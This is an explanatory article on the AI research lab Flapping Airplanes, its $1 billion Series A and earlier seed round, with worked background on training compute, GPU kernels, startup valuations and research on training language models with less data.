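# Flapping Airplanes' $1 billion Series A of October 2026

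## The company, the round and the terms needed to follow them

Aidan Smith and the brothers Asher and Ben Spector founded Flapping Airplanes, an artificial intelligence (AI) research lab in San Francisco, in late 2025. On 21 October 2026, with no product on sale, the lab announced a $1 billion Series A, a sale of shares to investors. The venture capital firms Index Ventures and Lux Capital jointly led the round. Bloomberg reported a valuation of $6 billion, which was not in the company's announcement (EconoTimes, *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion; Bloomberg Reports $6 Billion Valuation*, 2026).

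*AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Asher Spector's explanation to Bloomberg that "demand for AI is going to outpace chip and data supply". Chips and data are separate shortages, and the lab works on both. It wants models that learn from less data, and it writes software to get more work out of each chip. To judge the bet, a reader needs to know roughly how developers build a language model and how investors value a young company.

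### Tokens, training and inference

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model might treat "learn" as one token and "relearning" as three. English text has roughly four tokens for every three words, and developers measure their training text in tokens. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how text is prepared and fed into a model. Developers clean the text, cut it into tokens and pack the tokens into sequences of a fixed length. The model then converts each token into a list of numbers that it can calculate with.

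The result of the calculation depends on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A large model has billions or trillions of them. Training sets their values, which start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. For each position in a sequence, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program checks the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the model gave the right token a 25% chance, the loss at that position is 1.39. The loss falls to 0.69 at 50% and zero at 100%. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch of text. The model picks up grammar, facts and some forms of reasoning during training because they help it predict the next token.

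Developers call this first and largest stage pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In the next stage, post-training, developers refine the model by training it on smaller, more specialized sets of examples and by rewarding good answers.

Inference means running the finished model with its parameters fixed. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026), a study of chatbot energy use, splits it into two phases. The model first processes the user's whole prompt, which a chip can do largely in parallel. Then it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) treats training as a one-time fixed cost and inference as a cost that recurs with every use. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before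 they answer raise the recurring cost because they generate many more tokens per question.

### Compute, GPUs and kernels

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. (People in the industry also use the word for the chips themselves.) The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses the standard estimate for training:

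training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, added over two passes. In the first, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. In the second, the training program needs about four more operations to work out how each parameter should change.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that trained a model of 881 million parameters on 50 billion tokens. The formula gives about 2.6 × 10^20 operations, which would take three days on hardware that performs a thousand trillion operations a second. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, nearly 400,000 times as many, according to the safety report as cited by the legal blog Inside Privacy.

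Most of this calculation happens on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed these chips to draw computer graphics, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Language models require much the same kind of calculation. A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU to carry out one step of a larger calculation. One kernel might multiply two large grids of numbers, while another might handle attention, the step that calculates how much each earlier token matters for the current one. Running a model takes a long series of kernels.

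A GPU rarely works at its full rated speed. It must fetch numbers from memory before doing arithmetic on them, and part of it can sit idle while one kernel finishes and the next starts. Discussing Nvidia's Blackwell chips, Hazy Research (2025), a group at Stanford University, said fast kernels depend mainly on loading data quickly enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. A chip's utilization is the share of its capacity that does useful work. Asher Spector told Bloomberg that another 10% of performance from each chip would be worth a great deal. On a chip at 40% utilization, that would mean reaching 44%. Flapping Airplanes seeks such gains through the megakernel, a single kernel that does the work of many so that the GPU does not stop between steps.

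### Short of data, short of compute, or both

A lab can run out of either data or computing power. Physicl, a Paris startup, generates 3D training data for "physical AI", meaning models that have to deal with objects and spaces (Stanciuc, 2026, *Paris start-up Physicl raises $10M to make training data for physical AI*). A robotics company may own plenty of chips and still lack this kind of data. A university group working on text usually has the opposite problem, since it can download far more than it has the computing power to process.

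The biggest developers are heading for both shortages at once. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the stock of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute that developers spend on pre-training grows fourfold a year. It also restates a rule from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) that a developer with a fixed amount of compute does best with about 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, the formula for training compute gives 120 times the square of the number of parameters, so four times the compute calls for a model twice as large and twice as many tokens. At that pace, a developer would want 32 times as much text after five years, when the web would have grown by only 16%. This calculation overstates how soon developers will run out of text, because it leaves out private archives, text that models generate and repeated use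 of the same text. But the gap is wide enough that it is hard to dispute that demand for text is outgrowing the supply.

Repeating text is the simplest way to train a model on less data. Stern and colleagues cite an earlier finding that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text, after which the benefit drops off quickly. But repetition saves no compute, because the formula counts every token the model processes, including repeated ones. When Kim and colleagues tuned a model of 300 million parameters on a fixed stock of 200 million tokens, the best setting was 16 passes, which took 16 times the compute of one pass. They got further by training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. Five such models take five times as much compute to train as one, and five times as much to run unless the developer then trains a single smaller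 model to imitate the group.

A company can also use more training data to reduce the cost of running its model. Inference costs rise with the number of parameters, so a company that expects millions of users would rather run a small model. To make that model good enough, the company trains it on far more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends; Kim and colleagues mention ratios of 2,000 tokens per parameter. Better kernels let the same chips finish the same calculation sooner, but they don't reduce the number of tokens the model needs.

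Data efficiency, or sample efficiency, is how well a model performs for a given amount of training data. It does not measure how much compute the model uses. TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026), a summary of an interview, reports that Smith, one of the lab's founders, suspects data-efficient models may not be cheaper to run and could even be larger, with the human brain as his precedent. This is a second-hand account of a hunch. If he is right, the lab's two lines of work depend on each other more than they first appear to, because methods that save data by calculating more become affordable only if calculation gets cheaper.

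### Funding rounds and what a valuation means

A startup whose sales don't cover its costs can pay its bills by selling new shares, usually in rounds, each with one negotiated price. The first large sale is usually the seed round, followed by Series A, Series B and so on through the alphabet. These names give the order of the rounds but little information about their size, although some amounts are much more common than others. Physicl's seed round raised $10 million. An August newsletter from Axios (2026) listed Series A rounds of $50 million for P-1 AI, which develops AI software for engineering, and $40 million for Aurelius Systems, which makes counter-drone technology. It also listed a €1 billion round for the Finnish satellite company Iceye, but that was a Series F. Flapping Airplanes raised a comparable sum in its Series A.

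A round normally has a lead investor, the firm that negotiates price and terms with the founders and often puts in the most money. Other investors then join on those terms. Two firms can share the role, as Index and Lux did.

The price of a round starts from the pre-money valuation, the value that the two sides agree for the company before the new money arrives. Adding that money gives the post-money valuation, and the new investors' share of the company follows from it:

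post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

new investors' share = new money ÷ post-money valuation

An invented company has 8 million shares, and its founders hold all of them. They and an investor agree that the company is worth $40 million, or $5 a share. The investor pays $10 million for 2 million new shares. The post-money valuation is $50 million and the investor owns $10 million ÷ $50 million, or 20%. The founders' stake has fallen from 100% to 80%, but 80% of $50 million is still $40 million, so on paper they have lost nothing. The $10 million belongs to the company, which can spend it on staff and chips.

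News reports often give a single "valuation" without specifying whether it is pre-money or post-money. Axios' *Air-defense startup Singularity secures $80 million* (2026), for example, gives a valuation of $400 million after an $80 million Series A. If this is the post-money figure, the new investors bought 20% of Singularity. If it is the pre-money figure, they bought $80 million ÷ $480 million, or just under 17%.

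Both figures come from a negotiation with a handful of buyers over a fraction of the company's shares, so neither is a market price for the whole company. Shares on a stock exchange trade every day among thousands of people, including some who sell because they think the price is too high. The buyers in a private round all want to own the company, and the valuation they agree to can stand for months or years without another trade to test it. It also doesn't show that anyone would pay the same price per share for the other 80%.

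The new investors' shares also often carry rights that other shares lack. A common one is the liquidation preference, which lets investors take their money back before other shareholders receive anything if the company is sold. Suppose a buyer later acquires the invented company for $30 million. The investor's 20% would be $6 million, but an investor with a simple preference can take the original $10 million instead, leaving $20 million for the founders, who hold the other 80% of the shares. The investor does better by giving up the preference and taking 20% only if the sale price is above $50 million. Below that price, a founder's share is worth less than an investor's. The $50 million valuation nonetheless counts all 10 million shares at $5, the price the investor paid for shares with the preference.

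## Research on training language models with less data, up to 2026

### How much text a person learns from

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. He estimates that a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens of text. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times.

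Other estimates of the human figure are well below or above his. BabyLM, an annual research competition, limits entrants to 100 million words (about 133 million tokens), roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13, and has a stricter track with a limit of 10 million words. Flapping Airplanes uses a much higher number, which startups.gallery's company profile, *Flapping Airplanes*, gives as "at most a few billion text tokens by adulthood". A training run of 30 trillion tokens is about 225,000 times BabyLM's 100-million-word figure, but only 10,000 times the human figure if a person sees 3 billion tokens.

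The lab's best-known estimate, which IQ.wiki's *Flapping Airplanes* quotes from the company's website, is that humans are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as data-efficient as existing models. If a person sees 3 billion tokens, a ratio of 100,000 implies a training run of 300 trillion tokens, at the top of Dwarkesh's range, and a ratio of 1,000,000 implies 3,000 trillion, far above it. The estimate is more consistent with the lab's other figure, that a person sees "at most a few billion" tokens, if the real intake is nearer 200 million. The company's website lists an email address for people who dispute the estimate.

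Token counts are also a rough guide to data efficiency, which depends on what the learner can do afterwards. A leading model has learned more law, chemistry and foreign languages than any one person, and some of its trillions of tokens taught it those subjects. But Frank (2023) points out that models seem to learn new tasks from a few examples in a prompt only after very large amounts of training, while children reason flexibly about unfamiliar tasks from an early age. The ratio of tokens could therefore overstate or understate the gap in data efficiency between models and people.

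### Sight, action and evolution

People learn from more than words. A forum post, *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, puts the input from all of a person's senses at around 5 petabytes (5 million gigabytes) a year, equivalent to about 1,000 trillion tokens. By that estimate, a one-year-old has taken in more data than any language model, and humans have no advantage in data efficiency.

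Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, replies that the raw quantity of sensory data means little because most of it is redundant. Someone sitting at a desk sees almost the same picture from one second to the next. Estimates of the information in an image are usually a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Dwarkesh's total for all the senses, from birth to adulthood, is tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, thousands of times less than the forum post's figure for a single year. If 100 billion is right, a training run of 100 trillion tokens is still 1,000 times as large.

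Dwarkesh also argues that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, although they miss much of this input. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but weaker evidence that the senses add little overall. A blind child still hears, moves about and handles objects, and a deaf child who signs receives a lot of language that a count of spoken words would miss.

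The objection from evolution is that hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped a newborn's brain, while a model starts from random numbers. Dwarkesh answers that the genome is too small to hold much knowledge. He puts it at 3 gigabytes (at two bits per base pair it is nearer 0.75), of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins. A leading model's parameters take up terabytes. He thinks evolution is more likely to have found a good learning procedure. Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* similarly says that people probably inherit an ability to learn language, not a store of linguistic information. If they are right, human data efficiency is real and evolution explains its origin. A research lab could also hope to find a learning procedure compact enough to fit in a genome.

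The same dispute comes up over driving, which a teenager can learn with about 20 hours of practice. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects that those hours only refine what the teenager learned over nearly two decades of life. Even counting about 16 years of physical experience, Dwarkesh finds that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager for their self-driving models. He also argues that even if trillions of tokens of pre-training stand in for evolution, they don't explain why language models need so much practice afterwards. A student might practice a textbook problem once or twice, but developers who train a model by rewarding good answers may have it attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

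The gap is probably real, though its size is uncertain by a factor of a hundred or more. Closing it may still not be worth a great deal of money. Dwarkesh notes that a developer can spread the cost of training over billions of uses, so a very wasteful process can still pay for itself. That works for common tasks, where the developer can collect or commission plenty of examples, but less well where examples are scarce. According to TBPN Digest, Asher Spector sees the demand for data efficiency in robotics, scientific discovery and trading, and among companies with little data of their own.

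### What a larger model can make up for

The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Dwarkesh guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. Larger models generally learn more from each token, so perhaps developers only need to build bigger ones. A formula from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), then at DeepMind, makes it possible to check. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this equation to the results:

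L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the average loss per token on text that the model has not seen before.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of training tokens, each of which the model sees once.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and a set the penalty for having a finite model. A is its scale, and a is how quickly it shrinks as N grows.
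- B and b do the same for the penalty for having finite data.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, the model penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163, giving a loss of 1.937. A developer with less text might try to reach the same loss with a larger model.

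| Training text (tokens) | Loss with 70 billion parameters | Parameters needed for a loss of 1.937 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 70 billion |
| 700 billion | 1.972 | 345 billion |
| 350 billion | 2.014 | about 150 trillion |
| 140 billion | 2.084 | no number is enough |

Matching the original loss with half the text requires a model five times as large, and with a quarter of the text, one more than 2,000 times as large. With a tenth of the text, a model of 700 billion parameters lowers the loss from 2.084 to 2.039. An infinitely large model would only reach 2.001, because the data penalty alone has grown to 0.311, more than the two original penalties combined. In this example, no model size can compensate for the missing text once it falls below about 320 billion tokens, a 4.4-fold cut.

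The limit is a little looser if the developer starts from the split between parameters and tokens that the formula favors, which is a smaller model and more text for the same compute. At that split, a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b, and moving a little compute from one to the other gains nothing. An infinitely large model removes the A/N^a penalty, so the B/D^b penalty can grow by a factor of 1 + b/a, or 1.82, before the loss rises above its original value. The text can then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, whatever the original size of the model. Dwarkesh rounds this to 10. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the same equation to newer models and text and got quite different exponents, a = 0.283 and b = 0.435, but its constants also give a limit of 8.5.

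Trained on 200 million tokens, Dwarkesh's estimate of human intake, an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.64. This means it would give the correct next token a probability of about 2.6% (a geometric average), compared with 14% for the 70-billion-parameter model in the table. To get the same loss from a thousandth of the text, a new training method would have to divide B by 6.9, or by 48 for a millionth. It could also raise b, so that each additional token helped more. Dwarkesh concludes that humans are on a different curve from current models.

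In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that losing a given amount of text hurts a large model more than a small one. They trained models of five sizes on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens, with repetition, and the gap in loss between models trained on less text and those trained on more widened with model size. The formula misses this effect because it adds the two penalties separately, which implies that the loss of text hurts models of every size equally. If the pattern holds elsewhere, the table overstates how much a larger model helps when text is scarce.

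### Repeated and reworded text

Developers can also use the text they have more than once. The finding that four passes are nearly as good as fresh text comes from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. Their experiments went up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens. They extended the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues by replacing the number of tokens with an effective number:

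effective tokens = D × [1 + R × (1 − e^(−r/R))]

Here D is the number of different tokens, r is the number of passes after the first, and R, estimated at about 15, is the most those extra passes can be worth, in multiples of D. By this equation, four passes (r = 3) are worth as much as a single pass over 3.7D different tokens, and no amount of repetition would be worth more than a single pass over about 16D different tokens.

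The curve flattens out but never turns upward, so it doesn't account for overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Kim and colleagues found that too many passes over the text cause this. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen it too and left most of the affected runs out of their fit.

Qin and colleagues found that R, the maximum number of extra copies of the text that endless repetition is worth, fell as models got larger and as the amount of fresh text per parameter rose. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, adding up to 120 billion tokens of repeated or reworded text. At 20 tokens per parameter, their equation gives an R of about 4 for a model of 600 million parameters and about 0.6 for one of 70 billion, although the latter is more than 100 times the size of any model they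 trained. They think the rule of four passes holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters at about 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models should make fewer passes.

The simplest way to make synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, is to reword existing text. Qin and colleagues had a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrite each document up to 16 times, for instance as a list of questions and answers or as a table. At 20 tokens per parameter, rewording had a higher maximum benefit than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters, and a lower one for models above about 190 million. Extrapolating, they expect rewording to be ineffective from 7 billion parameters upward. The comparison also overstates how much data rewording saves, because the rewriting model had already learned from trillions of tokens, and some of what it learned presumably ends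 up in the new text.

### Regularization, ensembles and distillation

A 2025 study by Kim and colleagues at Stanford has the most careful measurements of how well existing methods can perform with limited data. They used 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as Dwarkesh thinks a person takes in by adulthood, and set no limit on compute. They trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters and measured the loss on held-out text.

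Their baseline followed ordinary practice. For each model size, they tuned the number of passes and the learning rate, which is how far training moves the parameters at each step. Their lowest loss was 3.75. The large models were overfitting, and the one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million.

Regularization is the general name for methods that discourage overfitting. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, in which the training program shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each step. A parameter stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it up, so a quirk of one document is less likely to leave a lasting mark. The usual setting is 0.1. The best setting here was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual strength. Larger models were now better at every step up in size, and the results fitted a simple curve:

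loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. At 1.4 billion the second term is already down to about 0.04, so there was little left to gain from a bigger model.

Kim and colleagues achieved a lower loss with ensembles, in which they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. The models differed only in their random starting values and the order in which they saw the documents. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a loss below 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size. One explanation, which the paper takes from earlier theoretical work, is that text contains many overlapping clues, and models with different starting points tend to learn different subsets of them. Ensembles improved further when each model made twice as many passes over the data and used half the weight decay that would be best for a single model, which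 made it overfit a little more. Kim and colleagues estimated that an ensemble of infinitely many infinitely large models would reach a loss of 3.17.

To convert losses into data savings, the researchers ran the baseline on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and used the resulting curve to estimate how much text it would need to match each new result. The baseline would need 2.09 times as much text to match the best single model, which had 1.4 billion parameters. To match the best ensemble, five models of that size trained on 200 million tokens, it would need 750 million tokens, or 3.75 times as much. The abstract's higher figure, 5.17 times, is the estimate for the infinite ensemble.

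The saving is expensive. At 16 passes, training the five models takes about 1.3 × 10^20 operations. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter would pair 200 million tokens with a model of only 10 million parameters, and training that takes about 1.2 × 10^16 operations, less by a factor of 11,000. (The baseline models were also far larger than the rule recommends, so the extra cost over the baseline is much smaller.)

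Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate an ensemble, so that only one model has to be run. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without any prompt, mixed that text with the original 200 million tokens and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The ensemble's loss was 3.32, the student's was 3.36 and the best ordinary model of the student's size had reached 3.57. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and needed an eighth of the computation to run. A student could also beat a single teacher of its own size. It reached a loss of about 3.43, which a single model trained with strong weight decay would only approach at enormous size.

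Lower loss also came with better results on simple tests. On three sets of questions about everyday physics and school science, the best ensemble beat the best baseline model by 9% on average.

The paper's largest data saving, 17.5 times, came from further training an existing model. Kim and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on another 4 billion tokens, all of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. The same starting model, trained on the full 73 billion tokens with another team's settings, averaged 39.2%. Part of the gain came from better settings rather than the ensemble. With 4 billion tokens, the other team's settings gave 30.6%, and using fewer examples per training step raised that to 34.5%. Better settings might also have helped the model trained on 73 billion tokens. Meta had already trained Llama on trillions of tokens,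 so the result concerns learning a specialty rather than learning language from scratch.

### Masking, diffusion and recursion

In 2025 several groups reported that diffusion language models do better than ordinary ones when text is scarce. During training, a diffusion model fills in randomly hidden tokens in a passage, using the text on both sides of each gap rather than only the tokens before it. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model has new gaps to fill when it sees the same passage again.

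Xu and colleagues tested whether that explained the diffusion models' advantage. They trained a diffusion model and an ordinary model, each with 257 million parameters, on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With the much stronger weight decay that Kim and colleagues recommend, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, which are roughly level because the diffusion figure is an upper bound. The results were similar at 140 million and 664 million parameters. Most of the reported advantage had come from comparing diffusion models with ordinary models that were overfitting.

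Hiding tokens still proved useful. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens masked, and had them predict the next token both times. When added to strong weight decay, this lowered the loss at all five sizes they tried, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and with all five random starting points. The gain was small, rising from 0.006 for the smallest model to 0.03 for the largest, whose loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. The team estimates that the method helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text. The largest model also scored higher on six of eight tests, including a rise of 10.2 points on one set of yes-or-no questions. Training takes more compute because the model processes each passage twice, but running the finished model takes no more than before.

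*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) presents RecursiveGPT, a model designed to use more compute without adding parameters by sending each token through the same layers repeatedly instead of through a longer stack of different ones. With 10 million to 100 million words of text, ordinary models often got worse beyond a certain size, while RecursiveGPT kept improving as it used more compute. It beat a strong model from the 2025 BabyLM competition on every test at 100 million words and came close to the best entries at 10 million. These comparisons are with other small models and don't measure how close any of them comes to a child, who learns from a similar amount of language.

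*When Data Is Scarce* (2026), another paper on scarce text, reports a method that reduces compute by a factor of 8 to 10. Its models keep many of their connections at zero during training and still match the accuracy of full models. The method does not reduce the amount of text they need.

Flapping Airplanes' staff do not appear to have published any papers on data-efficient training. According to IQ.wiki, the lab had not yet disclosed its research projects or methods in early February 2026.

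### The size of the gain the lab wants

Press accounts and investors have described very large improvements as the lab's ambition, but a target of a thousandfold or more cannot be traced to a founder's own words. The range of 100,000 to 1,000,000 is the company's estimate of how far models are behind people in data efficiency, and The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* also reports it that way. TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with Smith, which does not quote him directly, says adapting AI to a specialized field would become a million times easier if the lab achieved a million-fold improvement. In Index Ventures' *Taking Flight*, an investor in the lab describes a belief that models could be "orders of magnitude more data-efficient" but gives no number. The Decoder reports a specific goal for a rival, Core Automation, whose founder Jerry Tworek wants models that need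 100 times less data.

Any of these would far exceed what researchers have measured. If masked inputs multiplied the best ensemble's 3.75-fold gain by their full 1.3, a combination Xu and colleagues did not test, the total would be just under 5. Reaching 1,000 would take more than five separate gains as large as the ensemble's, all multiplying in full, and reaching 100,000 would take nearly nine.

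The curves in Kim and colleagues' paper suggest why further improvements of the same kind may not be enough. As they added text, the loss fell at almost the same rate under all three of their training methods, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. In the scaling law, their improvements reduced B but barely changed b. Such an improvement saves the same proportion of text at every scale, so the saving does not grow to a thousandfold as more text is added. The lab seems to agree that it needs something different. The Decoder reports that the lab is considering new loss functions and possibly a replacement for gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model's parameters in training. Every result above with a measured data saving relies on gradient descent. The lab writes its own GPU software partly so that it can try unusual methods at a reasonable speed.

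A constant proportion would mean that a saving at 200 million tokens also holds at 10 trillion. But 10 trillion tokens is more than 6,000 times the largest dataset in those experiments, which had 1.6 billion, and Kim and colleagues describe their analysis as preliminary. Qin and colleagues found evidence against a constant saving, at least for repetition and rewording, which lose value as models grow.

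A more basic difference from a leading lab's training run is that Kim and colleagues' largest models had seven parameters for every token of text. Such a model can easily memorize what it reads, and much of the saving came from preventing that. A model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens has 20 tokens for every parameter, so it has much less room to memorize and less to gain from preventing it. Matching the proportions of the best ensemble on 100 trillion tokens would require five models of 700 trillion parameters each.

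Small experiments can also underestimate a method. Frank describes the ability to learn from examples in a prompt as appearing only with very large amounts of training data, so a test at 200 million tokens would have missed it. A new learning method might have similar strengths that appear only with more data. A lab that tests its ideas in small experiments will therefore discard some good ones, and the only remedy is to run more of the tests at a larger size, which takes a lot of compute. However, small experiments are already close to the right size for a company with a few billion tokens of its own records. Savings of two to four times could matter to such a company even if they never carry over to the largest models.

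## The founding of the lab and its $180 million seed round

### The founders

When Flapping Airplanes announced its plans in January 2026, Ben Spector was 25 and his brother Asher 26, according to David Cahn's post *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, which explains why his firm, Sequoia Capital, invested. Ben started at MIT and moved to Stanford for a doctorate under Chris Ré, the computer scientist who leads Hazy Research, where Ben worked on GPU software. He also co-founded Prod, a student-run startup incubator. Index Ventures credits him with helping to shape four companies early on: Cursor, which makes an AI code editor; Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data; Etched, which designs chips; and Decart, which makes video models. *Better Wings*, a post by GV, another investor, puts the combined value of the companies around Prod at more than $50 billion. Neither firm estimates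 how much of that value came from Prod's help.

Asher Spector studied statistics at Harvard and had recently finished a doctorate in it at Stanford. He is also a former North American debating champion. The third founder, Aidan Smith, spent three years at Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, while a student at Georgia Tech. He is a Thiel fellow, part of a program in which the investor Peter Thiel's foundation pays young people to pursue their own projects instead of a degree.

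Asher Spector said on 28 January 2026 that the company was about two months old, which puts its founding in late November 2025. Sequoia's page on the company dates their partnership to 2025, so Sequoia must have committed within weeks of the founding, if not before. Index had been watching the brothers for longer. One of its investors had known Asher since they were students at Harvard, and another met Ben by chance in Ré's office and went for a two-hour walk with him.

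### The name

People who think AI need not imitate the brain often point out that airplanes fly without flapping their wings. The founders reversed this comparison in the lab's name. On launch day, Asher Spector told TBPN, a daily live technology show, that airplanes are fantastic, so the lab did not want to build a bird, but it might help airplanes flap their wings. The airplanes are existing language models, and the flapping is whatever they could usefully borrow from biology. According to Index, the name also signals a willingness to question assumptions.

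### The money and the disputed lead

The seed round raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026) lists four investors: Google Ventures (Alphabet's venture capital arm, now called GV), Sequoia, Index and Menlo Ventures. Fortune (2026) lists the first three "and others". The investors bought 12% of the company if the $1.5 billion includes the new money, or 10.7% if it doesn't.

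GV and Index agree publicly that GV and Sequoia co-led the seed round, but they disagree about whether Index did too. GV wrote that it co-led with Cahn at Sequoia and that Index and Menlo participated. Index wrote that it co-led alongside GV and Sequoia. Cahn's post doesn't mention a lead. GV refers to "initial funding rounds", in the plural, which may explain the difference. If the $180 million came in more than one sale of shares, Index could have led one and only joined another, but none of the firms has published a breakdown.

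The disagreement leaves Index's part in setting the January price unclear. Index later co-led the October round at four times that valuation, by Stanciuc's calculation.

### What the founders planned to do

TBPN's hosts asked why a lab should try to do without the internet when anyone can download it. Asher Spector answered that people become intelligent without reading all of it, so current methods must be missing something. He did not rule out eventually training on the whole internet. He sees the brain as proof that learning from less data is possible, but said the lab doesn't have to use it as a template.

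His commercial argument was that AI works for chat, search and coding but has done less elsewhere because models are hard to teach. He said that getting a model to do a new job takes thousands of times more effort than telling a person what to do, and that a model a million times more data-efficient would be a million times easier to put into the economy. That overstates the gain, because a company that adopts an AI system also has to connect it to its records, check its work and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. If teaching the model were 80% of the total cost, a model that needed no teaching would make adoption only five times cheaper.

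The case is better for fields where more data is hard to get at any price. Besides robotics and scientific discovery, Asher Spector mentioned trading, which he called the most valuable next-token prediction problem in the world in purely economic terms. A trading firm wants to predict the next price much as a language model predicts the next word, but each market has only one history and nobody can produce more of it. (Much of the movement in prices is also random, and no improvement in learning will find a pattern that isn't there.)

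Many suppliers now offer to train a model on an ordinary company's records or to improve the model by reinforcement learning, in which it practices a task and the training program rewards good attempts. Smith said suppliers and clients are both unhappy, because the suppliers ask for more data and the clients have already handed over everything they have.

He also thinks reinforcement learning itself is wasteful, because a model that learns one task this way gets little better at others. So developers build another environment, a simulated setting where the model can practice, for every new skill. This reminded Smith of the early days of AI, when researchers designed filters by hand to detect eyes and noses in pictures, before they found that a program could learn such features from enough examples.

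Asher Spector was milder about this. He expects there will always be some demand for custom data, because the world has a long tail of unusual tasks. He framed the choice as paying to collect data for each task or paying once for research that makes every later task cheaper. If the data for one task costs $1 million and $180 million of research cuts that by 90%, the research pays for itself after 200 tasks. If it cuts the cost by only 10%, it takes 1,800 tasks, and if it fails, the developer loses the $180 million.

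Neither founder promised a model that would beat the leading ones at everything. Asher Spector said that even in the best case, the lab's models would probably know fewer facts and would not have memorized all of Harry Potter, though he conceded that such memorization is useful in some ways. He expected the models to be "different and weird", with abilities that people would find uses for later.

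He thought revenue could wait, because having to look after customers makes it harder for a company to develop deep technology. The lab would stick to research until it felt it had a technical edge. It planned to work with companies after that, partly because their problems would be useful to the research. In the meantime, it would publish some results "reasonably soon".

### Small experiments and young researchers

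The lab had 11 people at the time of the interview, and Asher Spector said the money was mainly for compute. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU per hour, $150 million of the $180 million would rent about 5,700 GPUs for a year. That is a lot for 11 people, but the largest developers train a single model on tens or hundreds of thousands.

He argued that this was enough to begin with, because most radical ideas fail, usually at small scale, where a failed test uses little compute. An idea that works should show strong signs early, so a lab needs much less compute to start developing a tenfold improvement than to achieve a 10% one.

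Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, if a model is trained on 200 million tokens, a method that made the text go 10% further would lower the loss by about 0.05. One that made it go ten times further would lower the loss by about 0.93, or 18 times as much. Training runs with the same settings end at different losses, so researchers repeat them to tell a real improvement from luck. The number of repeats they need falls with the square of the size of the effect, so the 10% improvement would take more than 300 times as many runs to confirm as the tenfold one.

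So the argument holds for methods that already work on small models, but not for those that help only at large scale.

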